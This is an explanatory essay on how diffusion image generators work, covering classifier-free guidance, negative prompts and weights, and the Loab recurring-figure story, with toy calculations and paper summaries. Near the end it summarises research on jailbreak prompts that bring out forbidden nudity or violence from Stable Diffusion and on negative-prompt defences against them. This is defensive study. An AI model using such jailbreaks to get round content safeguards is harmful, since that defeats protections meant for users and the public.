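# How negative prompts and classifier-free guidance can produce recurring uncanny figures in diffusion models

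## What are the recurring figures, and how does a diffusion model make an image?

Text-to-image generators are programs that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Since 2022, some users have reported recognisable figures that keep appearing in pictures whose prompts don't describe them. The most famous is Loab, a red-cheeked woman with a fixed stare. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) mentions another, Crungus, a male figure that the streamer Guy Kelly had produced earlier with the Craiyon app. Most generators of that period were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains.

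### The Loab record

In April 2022 Steph Maj Swanson, an American artist and writer in Sweden who posts as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative weights. A negative weight is a minus sign on a prompt, and she took it as a request for the picture least like the words. She typed "Brando::-1", after the actor Marlon Brando. In an interview carried by Taipei Times (2024), she said the result was a black logo with green lettering that read "DIGITA PNTICS". She wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, so she typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". Waite (2022) reports in *Loab* that this prompt produced four images, all of the same long-haired woman. One looked like an album cover, and the woman's name, Loab, came from its lettering.

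Swanson then gave the generator a picture of Loab and a generated picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, with no text. The results were gory. She kept crossing them with other images, and PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* quotes her claim that "almost all descendent images contain a recognizable Loab". She told the AFP news agency, in the interview that Taipei Times carried, that the woman sometimes vanished for a few generations and then came back. She published all this in a Twitter thread on 6 September 2022.

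Swanson has never publicly named the software she used. She told Vice, in *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, that she "can't confirm or deny which model it is", but that Loab exists in several. She was more cautious with PC Gamer, saying that the pattern seemed to hold across models but that she had not experimented much. She denies retouching the images. The forum post *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1* describes an early attempt to repeat her second prompt, which failed on a tool that ignored the minus sign. Without the original model, any explanation of Loab in particular is an inference from how such systems generally work.

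The record raises four questions, and an answer to one of them may do nothing for the others.

- **Why does one figure repeat?** A single prompt gave four pictures of what looks like one person, where a generator would normally vary the person along with the background.
- **Why is it a face?** The words "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" mention no human being, with or without a minus sign.
- **Why does it disturb?** Here the record itself is uneven. Waite calls the first four pictures mostly fairly normal-looking, and the blood arrived only with the image crossings, so a sad, inflamed face and a scene of gore may need different explanations.
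- **Why does it persist?** Swanson's claim is that the woman survives mixture after mixture. Read, in *Loab an AI horror story*, looked through the thread and found plenty of unsettling pictures in which the figure is not particularly like Loab, so the amount of persistence is itself open to some doubt.

### The map and the farthest point

Most retellings explain Loab with a map. In the version Swanson gave Waite, related ideas lie close together on the map, and a prompt such as "Marlon Brando" starts a walk towards the Brando region. A negative weight is then a request for the image farthest from that region. Read similarly describes a negative weight as an instruction to find the point farthest from the prompt, and Pfefferkorn and Sunde put Loab on the outer edge of a globe.

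This description gets the procedure wrong, though it is easy to remember. At each step, a diffusion sampler, the routine that turns noise into an image, computes a new direction from the unfinished image and follows it. Swanson's version fairly describes this as a "walk", but the sampler has no preset destination and does not search through finished pictures for the farthest point.

Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the image farthest from a given logo, measured pixel by pixel, has every value at whichever extreme is more distant. That image is a harsh negative of the logo and looks nothing like a photograph of a woman. Loab looks like a photograph because something in the process keeps favouring plausible images, which a search for maximum distance would not do.

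### Learning to remove noise

Training begins with finished images and ruins them. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs the other way. Write x₀ for a clean image, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and ε for a list of random numbers of the same length, each an independent draw from a bell curve. The noisy image at level t is a mixture:

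x_t = a_t x₀ + σ_t ε

As t rises, a_t falls from about 1 towards 0 and σ_t climbs from about 0 towards 1, until only noise is left. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive this mixture from a long chain of small additions of noise. The additions combine into a single step because the sum of independent bell-curve noises is also bell-curve noise. Training can therefore jump straight to any noise level.

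The neural network takes the noisy image and the level t and outputs ε̂, a prediction of the noise. The training program compares ε̂ with the noise it actually mixed in, adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, and repeats this across the whole collection of images. Training involves little else, and no step stores a picture under a name.

The prediction can't be exact, because many different pairs of image and noise add up to the same noisy image. The answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average over all those pairs, with likelier pairs counting for more. Turning the mixture formula round gives a running estimate of the finished image:

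x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / a_t

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this estimate as the posterior mean, the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The estimate is blurry when the image is mostly noise, because it averages many different images, and it sharpens as the noise decreases and the possible images become almost identical.

The same prediction has a second reading, and guidance depends on it. The score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest (in symbols, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density). *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) gives the conversion:

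score = −ε̂ / σ_t

The minus sign is there because noise moved the image away from plausible ones, and the way back is in the opposite direction. Developers may also train a network to output the clean image or the score directly, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes, and simple algebra converts each kind of output into the others.

Here, "more probable" means more probable among noisy images at level t, whose distribution is a smoothed version of the training data's. The score is also local. It gives the direction in which probability increases fastest from the current noisy image, but doesn't show what image the process will end with.

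In a toy example, an "image" is a single number, and the training collection is half +1s and half −1s. For a noisy value of 0.2, the best estimate of the clean image is 0.02 when noise makes up 99 per cent of the variance, which is close to an even blend of the two. At 20 per cent noise the estimate is 0.71, and at 4 per cent it exceeds 0.999. At the 20 per cent level, the noise prediction is −0.98 and the score is +2.19. The noise has probably lowered the value from +1, so probability rises as the value increases.

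### From random noise to a picture

Generation runs the learned process from the noisy end. The sampler draws pure random noise, obtains a noise prediction from the network, takes a small step and repeats. Samplers differ in the form of the step. One of the simplest is DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, which can run without adding any fresh noise along the way:

x_next = a_next x̂₀ + σ_next ε̂

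In words, the sampler takes its current estimate of the finished image and adds back slightly less of the predicted noise than before. Other samplers add a little new randomness at each step. Guidance and negative prompts affect the image only by changing the predicted noise, ε̂, before it enters the formula.

In the toy case, a step from 20 per cent noise to 4 per cent moves the value from 0.20 to 0.50. The estimate rises from 0.71 to practically 1, and the remaining steps move the value towards it. A slight early lean therefore becomes a nearly certain result, because each new direction depends on where the last step ended. Lai and colleagues describe the equivalent in real images as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which broad structure forms before detail. If a face-like arrangement of light and dark forms while the picture is still mostly noise, later steps will tend to develop it into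 a face and add details such as eyes.

The starting noise comes from a random seed, a number that fixes the output of the computer's random number generator. With the same seed, prompt and settings, an image generator gives the same picture, apart from small differences between machines. Changing the seed changes the picture. In the toy case, a starting value of −0.2 would have ended at −1, but 0.3 would have ended at +1, as 0.2 did, so it isn't odd for different starts to end in the same place.

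With real images there are far more possible endings. An ordinary prompt such as "a woman" usually gives a different woman for each seed, so four Loabs from one prompt need explaining. A generator that returns four pictures at once normally starts each one from its own noise. Swanson's probably did too, but nobody can check.

### Latents, text and the empty prompt

Many generators add and remove noise on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on its pixels. The compression is done by an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand, one to compress an image and the other to expand it again. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model from 2022, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four values each (16,384 numbers), a 48-fold reduction. The formulas stay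 the same, with x now standing for the latent, and the expanding network turns the last latent into a visible picture.

The word "latent" has caused a lot of confusion in writing about Loab. When journalists say "latent space", they generally mean a map of concepts. In such a generator, the latent is a small coded picture whose top left corner still corresponds to the top left corner of the image. The map of concepts is more like a different component, the text encoder, which turns a prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents the text. A common choice is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks for text and images. Pfefferkorn and Sunde correctly say that CLIP places matching texts and images close together and mismatched ones further apart. Swanson suggested to PC Gamer that Loab might appear in several models because they all use CLIP in some way, though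 she offered this as a guess.

The embedding is an extra input to the network, not a place the sampler moves toward. The network receives it at every step, along with the noisy image and the noise level, and it changes the network's prediction. We can write this prediction as ε̂(x_t, c), where c stands for the prompt. Even a meaningless string can have this effect, because a CLIP-type text encoder breaks unfamiliar words into fragments that it has numbers for. "DIGITA PNTICS" therefore gets an embedding just as "Marlon Brando" does, but the effect of "DIGITA PNTICS" on the picture is hard to predict because few if any training captions contained those words.

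During training, developers blank out the captions for a fraction of the images, so the same network also learns to remove noise without a description. Its output for the empty prompt, ε̂(x_t, ∅), is called the unconditional prediction. Running the whole loop on this prediction alone would produce an image typical of the training collection, so a model trained mostly on portraits would lean towards portraits. The empty prompt is therefore not a neutral baseline, which matters for any procedure that measures other prompts against it.

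We can add captions to the toy case by calling +1 "day" and −1 "night". At the earlier noisy value of 0.2, with 20 per cent noise, the noise prediction is −1.55 for "day" and −0.98 for the empty prompt. The difference, −0.57, is the contribution of "day" at that step. One step later, at 0.50, the unconditional prediction already points to +1, and "day" contributes almost nothing. The effect of a prompt therefore varies from step to step and depends on what the unfinished image already contains. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between the predictions with the prompt and with the empty prompt, ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t, ∅).

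## What does the guidance scale do?

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that images sampled without guidance are often incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear. An early remedy, classifier guidance, used a second network that could recognise objects in noisy images to steer the sample towards a more recognisable version of the requested object, such as a dog. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got a similar effect from the image model alone, and almost every text-to-image diffusion model now uses their method.

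### Two predictions and a multiplier

The model learns to make the unconditional prediction by training with some captions blanked out, which takes a one-line change to the code. Ho and Salimans tested this on models that took class labels such as "malamute" instead of sentences. Blanking 10 or 20 per cent of the labels worked about equally well, and blanking 50 per cent worked worse.

During generation, the program runs the network twice at every step on the same noisy image, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt. It then combines the two predictions:

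ε̂_guided = ε̂(x_t, ∅) + s × [ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t, ∅)]

The sampler then uses ε̂_guided in place of ε̂. At s = 0, the prompt cancels out. At s = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the formula extrapolates from the unconditional prediction past the conditional one. A negative s extrapolates in the opposite direction, which Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) call sign-flipped guidance in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*.

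Papers define the guidance scale in two ways that differ by one, which causes a lot of confusion. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) ε̂(x_t, c) − w ε̂(x_t, ∅), where w measures only the exaggeration, so s = 1 + w and their w = 3 is a scale of 4. Maleki and Pourmoazemi use the same scale as the formula above but call it λ, and most newer papers also use that scale, under various letters. All scales from here on are values of s. A common default for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

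The day-and-night example shows the size of the effect. At the noisy value 0.2, the noise prediction was −0.98 for the empty prompt and −1.55 for "day". With s = 7.5, the guided prediction is about −5.3 and the running estimate of the finished image is about 2.9, although every image in that training collection is either +1 or −1. The next step takes the value past 1, to 1.75. There, the predictions with and without "day" are almost identical, so multiplying their difference by 7.5 has almost no effect. The estimate drops back to 1, and the remaining steps bring the value down to 1 as well.

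The overshoot does no harm here because the example's predictions are exact. A trained network's predictions may be inaccurate at a value like 1.75, because such values rarely occur at that noise level in training.

### The distribution that the formula suggests

Bayes' rule explains why anyone would expect this formula to work. Write p(x) for the probability density of an image in the training data, p(x | c) for its density among images with prompt c, and p(c | x) for the probability that c describes image x. Then:

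p(x | c) = p(x) × p(c | x) / p(c)

Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image. The term p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears, and what remains is:

score with prompt − score without prompt = gradient of log p(c | x)

The rescaled difference between the two predictions is therefore the direction in which the image's match to the prompt improves fastest. Multiplying it by s and adding the unconditional score gives the gradient of log [p(x) × p(c | x)^s]. The guided sampler would therefore seem to draw images from the tilted distribution, whose density is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^s.

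Raising the exponent s strongly favors images that match the prompt better. Suppose two images are equally common in the training data, and the prompt fits one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. The better match comes up twice as often as the other at s = 1, and about 181 times as often (2^7.5) at s = 7.5.

Ho and Salimans already noted a gap in this argument. The derivation holds for exact scores, but a network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function. In practice, there may be no classifier whose gradient matches the difference between the two predictions.

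A one-dimensional example shows the extrapolation. Suppose the unconditional distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the conditional distribution is a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the tilted density is proportional to the conditional density to the power s times the unconditional density to the power 1 − s. According to Maleki and Pourmoazemi, when bell curves are multiplied, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and the new mean is the average of the old means weighted by precision. The tilted density therefore has precision s + (1 − s) = 1 and mean s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s.

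So the tilted distribution is N(2s, 1). At s = 1 it is centred on 2, like the conditional distribution, and at s = 7.5 it is centred on 15. That is thirteen standard deviations from the conditional mean, and the conditional density there is about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ of its peak. A user who asked for a typical "2" would get a value that essentially never occurs, with or without the prompt.

In this extreme example, p(c | x) grows like e^(2x), although a real probability cannot exceed 1. The variance also stays at 1 at every guidance scale, so the example shows no loss of variety.

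### Why the sampler draws from something else

The Bayes argument holds at each noise level separately, but sampling passes through all of them. A diffusion sampler draws correctly from a distribution if its scores at every level are those of noisy versions of that same distribution. For the tilted distribution, this means tilting the clean data first and then adding noise. Guidance reverses that order by tilting the network's scores for data that already contain noise.

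The order matters because adding noise averages neighbouring densities, and raising an average to a power gives a different result from averaging the powers. For example, squaring the average of 0 and 1 gives 0.25, while averaging their squares gives 0.5.

Bradley and Nakkiran found a case that they could solve exactly. The unconditional distribution is N(0, 2) and the conditional one N(0, 1), so the prompt narrows the data without moving it. They compared the tilted distribution with the output of two guided samplers: DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, and DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), which adds some at each step. Without guidance the two samplers give the same distribution. With guidance all the results stay centred on zero, but their variances separate:

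| | Variance | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 2 / (s + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Guided DDPM | (2 − 2^(2−2s)) / (2s − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Guided DDIM | 2^(1−s) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

At the common default guidance scale of 7.5, guided DDIM samples have about a twentieth of the variance of the tilted distribution. They therefore lose much more variety than the Bayes argument predicts, and the amount lost depends on the sampler.

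Bradley and Nakkiran also showed that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided DDPM step is equivalent to an ordinary step for the prompt followed by a correction. The correction, a procedure called Langevin dynamics, moves the image slightly along the score of a tilted version of the noisy data and adds a little noise. At guidance scale s, the exponent in that tilt is 2s − 1, so a scale of 7.5 gives an exponent of 14. The proof doesn't cover DDIM, which they describe as the more common choice, and they leave open why the two samplers seem so similar in practice when they can differ so much in theory.

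In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied where guided samples end up. Their central case has two classes of data that don't overlap, so every member of the wanted class matches its label with probability 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the tilted distribution is the same at every guidance scale. But a guided sampler with exact scores still crowds its samples against the edge of the wanted class that is farthest from the other class.

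This happens because guidance overshoots, as in the day-and-night example. While an unfinished image is still compatible with both classes, the predictions with and without the label differ a lot, so guidance pushes the sample hard away from the unwanted class and past the far edge of the wanted one. As the noise decreases, the scores draw the sample back towards the data, and it stops at the first data it reaches, which are at that outer edge. In the day-and-night example, the class contained only one image, so the sample could only stop there. Chidambaram and colleagues call these outputs "archetypes" of the class. I take "archetype" here to mean an extreme member of the class, which need not be a typical one.

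They also proved a version for overlapping bell curves, where the unconditional distribution is an equal mix of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). This is more realistic than the example that ended at 15, because the match probability levels off at 1. Samples still move into the tail, but more slowly. As the scale s grows, the chance of a sample landing below √(s − 1) shrinks exponentially. The proofs are one-dimensional and concern very large scales, so they establish a tendency but not how far a photograph will move at a scale of 7.5.

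Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, have since derived the exact density produced by samplers that add no fresh noise. It is the tilted density multiplied by a correction factor. For scales above 1, the factor lowers an image's probability according to how strongly the scores with and without the prompt disagreed along the path that led to it. If the disagreement is the same for every image at a given noise level, the factor is constant and doesn't affect the distribution.

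That happens with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). With noise mixed in as in the day-and-night example, the noisy versions are N(0, 1) and N(2a_t, 1), and their scores differ by 2a_t everywhere. The guided score at each noise level is then exactly the score of a noisy N(2s, 1), so a sampler with exact scores does produce samples centered on 15.

In other cases the factor can be severe. Jiang and Ma placed ten points evenly on a circle and made four neighbouring points twice as likely under the prompt as the other six. The tilted distribution gives the four favoured points equal probability at any scale. But in 200,000 guided samples at s = 3, the rarest of the four came up about two-thirds as often as the most common, and at s = 9 only a tenth as often. The two points at the ends of the row, next to the less likely points, were the ones that nearly vanished. The measured frequencies matched the formula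 to within about 2 per cent, so in this case the missing variety comes from guidance itself, not from a badly trained network.

### Variety, saturation and artefacts

The loss of variety was visible in the first experiments. Ho and Salimans used models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to generate 50,000 pictures at each of many guidance scales, and evaluated them with two measures. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match, and too uniform a batch raises it. Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises individual pictures confidently and the batch covers many classes.

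For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, FID was 1.80 at s = 1, reached its best value of 1.55 at s = 1.1, and rose to 12.6 at s = 2 and 26.2 at s = 5. Over the same range, Inception score rose from 54 to 260. At 128 by 128 pixels, FID was best at s = 1.3. The best scale for resembling the whole training collection is thus barely above 1. Users choose much higher values because individual pictures look cleaner and fit the request better. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided pictures, at s = 4, had saturated colours.

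Bradley and Nakkiran offer two possible reasons why guidance improves pictures. It may favour the cleaner part of a cluttered dataset, or it may keep the sampler in regions where the network learned accurate scores. The second benefit can't continue at ever larger scales if guidance also pushes samples outwards. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed examples in which, however small the error in the scores, a large enough scale sends almost every sample outside the data. The samples overshoot into regions where the network had little training, and an error there can stop them from returning.

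Their experiments only partly match the theory. On handwritten digits, samples overshot and came back as predicted, and the best-looking results came at s = 4, the largest scale tested that produced no visible return movement. On ImageNet, where the classes aren't neatly separated, they used the older classifier guidance and found no return movement even at s = 25. Brightness values there stayed within the permitted range of 0 to 255 up to s = 5, but at higher scales some fell outside it, and clipping them to the limits produced visible oddities. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many dimensions, where guidance can also increase the overall magnitude of the numbers being generated, which the paper calls norm amplification.

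Jiang and Ma recently ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight DDIM steps, using 1,000 captions as text prompts. To measure variety, they made 16 pictures for each of 100 captions and computed the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different pictures in a set.

| Scale | Saturation (real photographs: 0.33) | Effective number of different pictures out of 16 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 6.5 | 74.4 |
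| 7 | 0.26 | 5.4 | 67.7 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 5.2 | 68.7 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 71.6 |
| 19 | 0.43 | 5.4 | 74.9 |
| 23 | 0.47 | 5.7 | 82.3 |

(FID depends on the number and kind of pictures, so these values aren't comparable with the ones from 2022.)

Saturation rises throughout and exceeds that of real photographs at guidance scales between 11 and 15. Variety falls by about a fifth between 3 and 11, then slowly rises again. Jiang and Ma attribute the increase to distorted colours and broken structure, which make pictures differ without making them meaningfully varied. This is plausible, since FID worsens over the same range, but it means that more guidance reduces variety only until the pictures start to degrade. Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows the same dip and partial recovery.

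### Correcting the scale

Some remedies change when guidance acts. In Jiang and Ma's formula, a constant scale gives the noisiest steps about 200 times the weight of the cleanest ones under a standard noise schedule. Because the noisy steps determine layout and colour, Jiang and Ma argue that a constant scale encourages both repeated layouts and garish colours. Their schedule keeps the same average scale but weakens guidance at the start and end of sampling and strengthens it in the middle.

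On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an average scale of 23, the schedule reduced saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, level with real photographs, and FID from 82.3 to 74.5. Much of the colour damage was therefore avoidable. Most of the loss of variety remained, with the effective number of different pictures still falling from 6.8 at a scale of 3 to 5.2 at 23.

Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, change the scale according to the picture. A constant scale pushes every sample equally, including those that already satisfy the prompt, and they argue that this leads to stereotyped results. They start from a different assumption about what the network gets wrong: its conditional distribution is a blend, with a share π of the true conditional distribution and a share 1 − π of the unconditional one. Adding noise to a blend gives the same blend of noisy distributions,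 so the conflict between noising and tilting doesn't arise. Removing the unconditional share leads to the usual guidance formula, but with a scale that varies:

s = r / (r − (1 − π))

Here r is the probability that the prompt describes the current noisy image, divided by the prompt's overall probability. If π is 0.9, an image with r = 1 gets a scale of 1.1, one with r = 0.2 gets 2, and one with r = 0.12 gets 6. The sampler estimates r by comparing how well the predictions with and without the prompt account for each step it has just taken. A cap keeps the scale from growing without limit.

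Koulischer and colleagues report that their method performs significantly better than ordinary guidance on 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet images, and competitively with a method that applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels. With text prompts, their method gave complicated requests higher scales than simple ones. These results support the view that constant guidance pushes many samples further than necessary, though the advantage depends on a reasonable estimate of r and on errors that resemble a blend.

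A high guidance scale makes pictures from a single prompt more alike, which is relevant to recurring figures. Guidance works by extrapolation. Whatever the starting noise, each guided step exaggerates what separates the prompt from the average of the training collection, so less distinctive ways of satisfying the prompt become rare.

The guidance scale's effect is probably too weak to explain four pictures of one woman by itself. Even at its lowest, the variety in Jiang and Ma's test was equivalent to about five different pictures out of 16, and their score compares whole pictures, so it can't show how often the same face would return. Swanson's scale is also unknown, and her prompt had a minus sign, while all of these measurements used positive scales.

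## How does a negative prompt differ from a negative weight?

A negative prompt, a negative weight and "the opposite of a prompt" can be different calculations inside a generator, though popular accounts of Loab tend to treat them as the same request. Swanson used a minus sign with no positive prompt, whereas most research on negative prompts assumes that the user also supplies a positive one.

### Four calculations

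P is the network's noise prediction for the wanted prompt, N is its prediction for the unwanted prompt, and U is its unconditional prediction, all for the same noisy image at the same step. R is its prediction when the program reverses the unwanted prompt's embedding before passing it to the network.

| Operation | Guided prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Negative prompt beside a positive one | sP − (s − 1)N | 7.5P − 6.5N at s = 7.5 |
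| (b) Separate subtracted term | U + s(P − U) − λ(N − U) | 7.5P − 7.5N + U at s = λ = 7.5 |
| (c) Negative weight alone | U − η(N − U) | 7.5U − 6.5N at η = 6.5 |
| (d) Reversed text embedding | U + s(R − U) | 7.5R − 6.5U at s = 7.5 |

A negative prompt usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. The program starts from N instead of U and exaggerates the difference between N and P, which gives N + s(P − N), or sP − (s − 1)N. The user doesn't set the strength of the negative prompt separately, because it is always one less than the guidance scale. At a scale of 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

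This substitution can make guidance much stronger. The multipliers in each formula add up to 1, so the running estimates of the finished image combine in the same way as the noise predictions. In the day-and-night example, the estimate for "day" is always 1 and the estimate for "night" is always −1. With "day" as the positive prompt, "night" as the negative prompt and a scale of 7.5, the combined estimate is 7.5 × 1 − 6.5 × (−1) = 14 at every step, so sampling ends at 14. With the empty prompt in place of "night", sampling ended at 1 because the two predictions soon agreed, whereas the predictions for "day" and "night" never agree. Real prompts allow many images, and late in sampling the prediction depends mostly on the partly denoised picture, so the gap between the positive and negative predictions should usually narrow.

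If the user leaves the positive prompt empty, P becomes U, and the formula at a guidance scale of 7.5 becomes 7.5U − 6.5N. This equals U − 6.5(N − U), the formula Takagi and Sugiyama give for sign-flipped guidance, with a strength of 6.5. An ordinary negative prompt used alone can therefore have the same effect as a negative weight.

The strength of a "::-1" weight depends on how the program applies it. If the program multiplies the usual guidance difference by −1 at a scale of 7.5, η is 7.5. If it uses the weight itself as the guidance scale, η is 1 and the prediction is 2U − N. A program that first divides every weight by their total would turn a lone −1 into +1 and draw Marlon Brando. Swanson got a logo, so her program presumably didn't do this.

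Subtracting the unwanted prompt in a separate term keeps U in the sum and can give that prompt its own strength, λ. Papers choose the two strengths differently. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) uses P − λ(N − U), the table's formula with s = 1. It also calls this "negative prompting", so readers can't tell from the name alone which formula a paper has tested.

Reversing the embedding instead changes what goes into the network, not how the program combines the outputs. The program multiplies every number in the text embedding by −1 and feeds the result to the network as if it came from a normal prompt. A neural network is not linear, so there is no reason to expect R to be a mirror image of N.

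Writing "no glasses" in the positive prompt adds ordinary text, which the text encoder may handle badly, and is different from all four of these. Guo and Du (2025) note in *VSF* that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces one with glasses, sometimes more often than just asking for a scientist does.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the first close study of negative prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*. They used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps and the ordinary formula, in which N replaces U. To see when a word took effect, they looked at cross-attention, the part of the network that passes information from the prompt to regions of the image. An attention map shows how strongly each region is linked to a given word.

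In a picture of a woman, the attention map for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but didn't settle on her face until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. Ban and colleagues call this the delayed effect. The network calculates P and N separately from the same noisy image, so a negative prompt has no face to attach glasses to until the positive prompt has produced one.

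They measured the delay with ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. At each step, they divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related positive word, such as "glasses" by "woman". For nouns, the ratio peaked at the fifth step. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around the tenth, once there was an object to describe.

Ban and colleagues explain successful removal as neutralisation, in which both predictions come to contain the object in the same place and the subtraction cancels it. In one successful removal of a potted plant, the attention map lined up with the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, it didn't line up until step 8, when the object was nearly complete and only fine details changed.

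To cancel an object completely, the negative prompt must evoke it somewhat more strongly than the positive prompt does. Suppose the plant contributes one unit to P and one unit to N. At a scale of 7.5, the result is 7.5 − 6.5 = 1, so the whole plant remains. Cancelling it would take about 1.15 units in N (7.5 ÷ 6.5), which is plausible when only the negative prompt names the plant.

Their strangest finding is what they call reverse activation. In two illustrated examples, an object was absent from the picture made without a negative prompt but appeared when a negative prompt naming it was active only at the start. Using "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps produced glasses in the finished picture.

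The proposed explanation has two parts, illustrated by a tower in a plain sky. In the first, called the inducing effect, subtracting tower-like features from the sky leaves a tower-shaped pattern, much as adding them would, and the positive prediction begins to develop that pattern into a tower. The negative prompt cancels the tower if it stays on, but if the program removes it after a few steps, the positive prediction continues in the same direction and the tower appears. This second part is attributed to a momentum effect.

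To test the inducing effect, they used five pairs of prompts with ten seeds each and measured how much of the positive prediction pointed in the direction of the negative one. As they expected, that share was larger when the negative prompt was active. As evidence of momentum, they report that predictions at neighbouring steps had a cosine similarity of up to 99.5 per cent during the first 25 steps. This evidence is weaker, because neighbouring steps work on almost the same noisy image, so their noise predictions should be similar anyway.

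In one of their examples, a negative prompt introduced at the first step had to stay on for about ten steps to remove an object, but one introduced at the sixth step needed only about four. After step 11, it no longer worked. They therefore proposed using negative prompts only from step 5 to step 15, which should also preserve the picture's early layout.

They tested this with 1,000 prompts from each of six caption collections and five seeds per prompt, with GPT-4V as the judge. Restricting the negative prompt to the middle steps removed the object in 54 per cent of cases on average, against 63 per cent when it was applied at every step. (The published caption reverses these two rates, but the reported ratio of 85 per cent fits only this order.) GPT-4V rated the restricted version closer to the original picture in 83 per cent of comparisons. Human evaluators found higher removal rates, 65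 per cent for the restricted version and 80 per cent for the full one, and also rated the restricted version closer to the original. The restricted method therefore removes the object less often but preserves the background better.

Reverse activation doesn't explain Loab well. It produces whatever the negative prompt names, and Swanson's prompt named a logo and a skyline. It also depends on switching the negative prompt off partway through generation, and there is no sign in her account that she did this.

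Later papers have mostly built on these findings. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) repeats as background the finding that negative prompts applied early may introduce a feature, those applied in the middle remove it, and those applied late have little effect. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses the inducing effect deliberately, accumulating negative prompts to push pictures towards unusual versions of a subject. Neither paper independently replicates the measurements.

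A method called Dynamic Negative Guidance replaces the choice of fixed steps with a multiplier on the push. The multiplier is p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the current image shows the unwanted thing, so it is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 9 when p is 0.9. The push is therefore weak while there is nothing to remove, which agrees with the delay that Ban and colleagues observed. *Concept Removal Guidance* objects that the multiplier becomes extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimate as p approaches 1.

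### What happens without the empty prompt

The ordinary negative prompt has another weakness, which Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) call guidance collapse in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. If P and N are the same, sP − (s − 1)N equals N, so the generator follows the negative prompt as though the user had asked for it. In the day-and-night example, putting "day" in both boxes gives "day" a weight of 7.5 − 6.5 = 1.

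A prompt and a negative prompt can lead to similar predictions even when their texts differ. Jain and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts, which are written to bring out forbidden content without naming it and often look like random words. They found that the distance between P and N during sampling fell below 1 with a probability of 0.39 for jailbreak prompts and 0.10 for harmless ones.

Their remedy starts from the unconditional prediction and adds the scaled difference between the two prompts' predictions, U + s(P − N). This is the separate subtracted term with λ equal to s, which they credit to earlier work on combining several prompts. The result differs from that of the ordinary formula by U − N at any scale. At a scale of 7.5, this is a small correction when the two prompts lead to very different predictions, but when P and N are the same, the generator falls back on the empty prompt's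 prediction, U, instead of N.

Jain and colleagues tested a fuller method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an extra step that adjusts the noisy image when P and N are close. One set of jailbreak prompts for nudity succeeded 94 per cent of the time with no defence, 35 per cent with an ordinary negative prompt and 2 per cent with the full method. For violence, the rates were 99.6, 94.8 and 50 per cent, although they warn that automatic detection of violence is unreliable. Because the full method includes the extra step, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from restoring U.

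The problem with negative prompting is that its formula, N + s(P − N), leaves out U, so the generator has no other prediction to use when the two prompts agree. The choice of "anchor", the prediction from which guidance starts, does not change the result. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) describes negative prompting as anchored on the positive prompt, which corresponds to P + (s − 1)(P − N), but this expands to the same sum.

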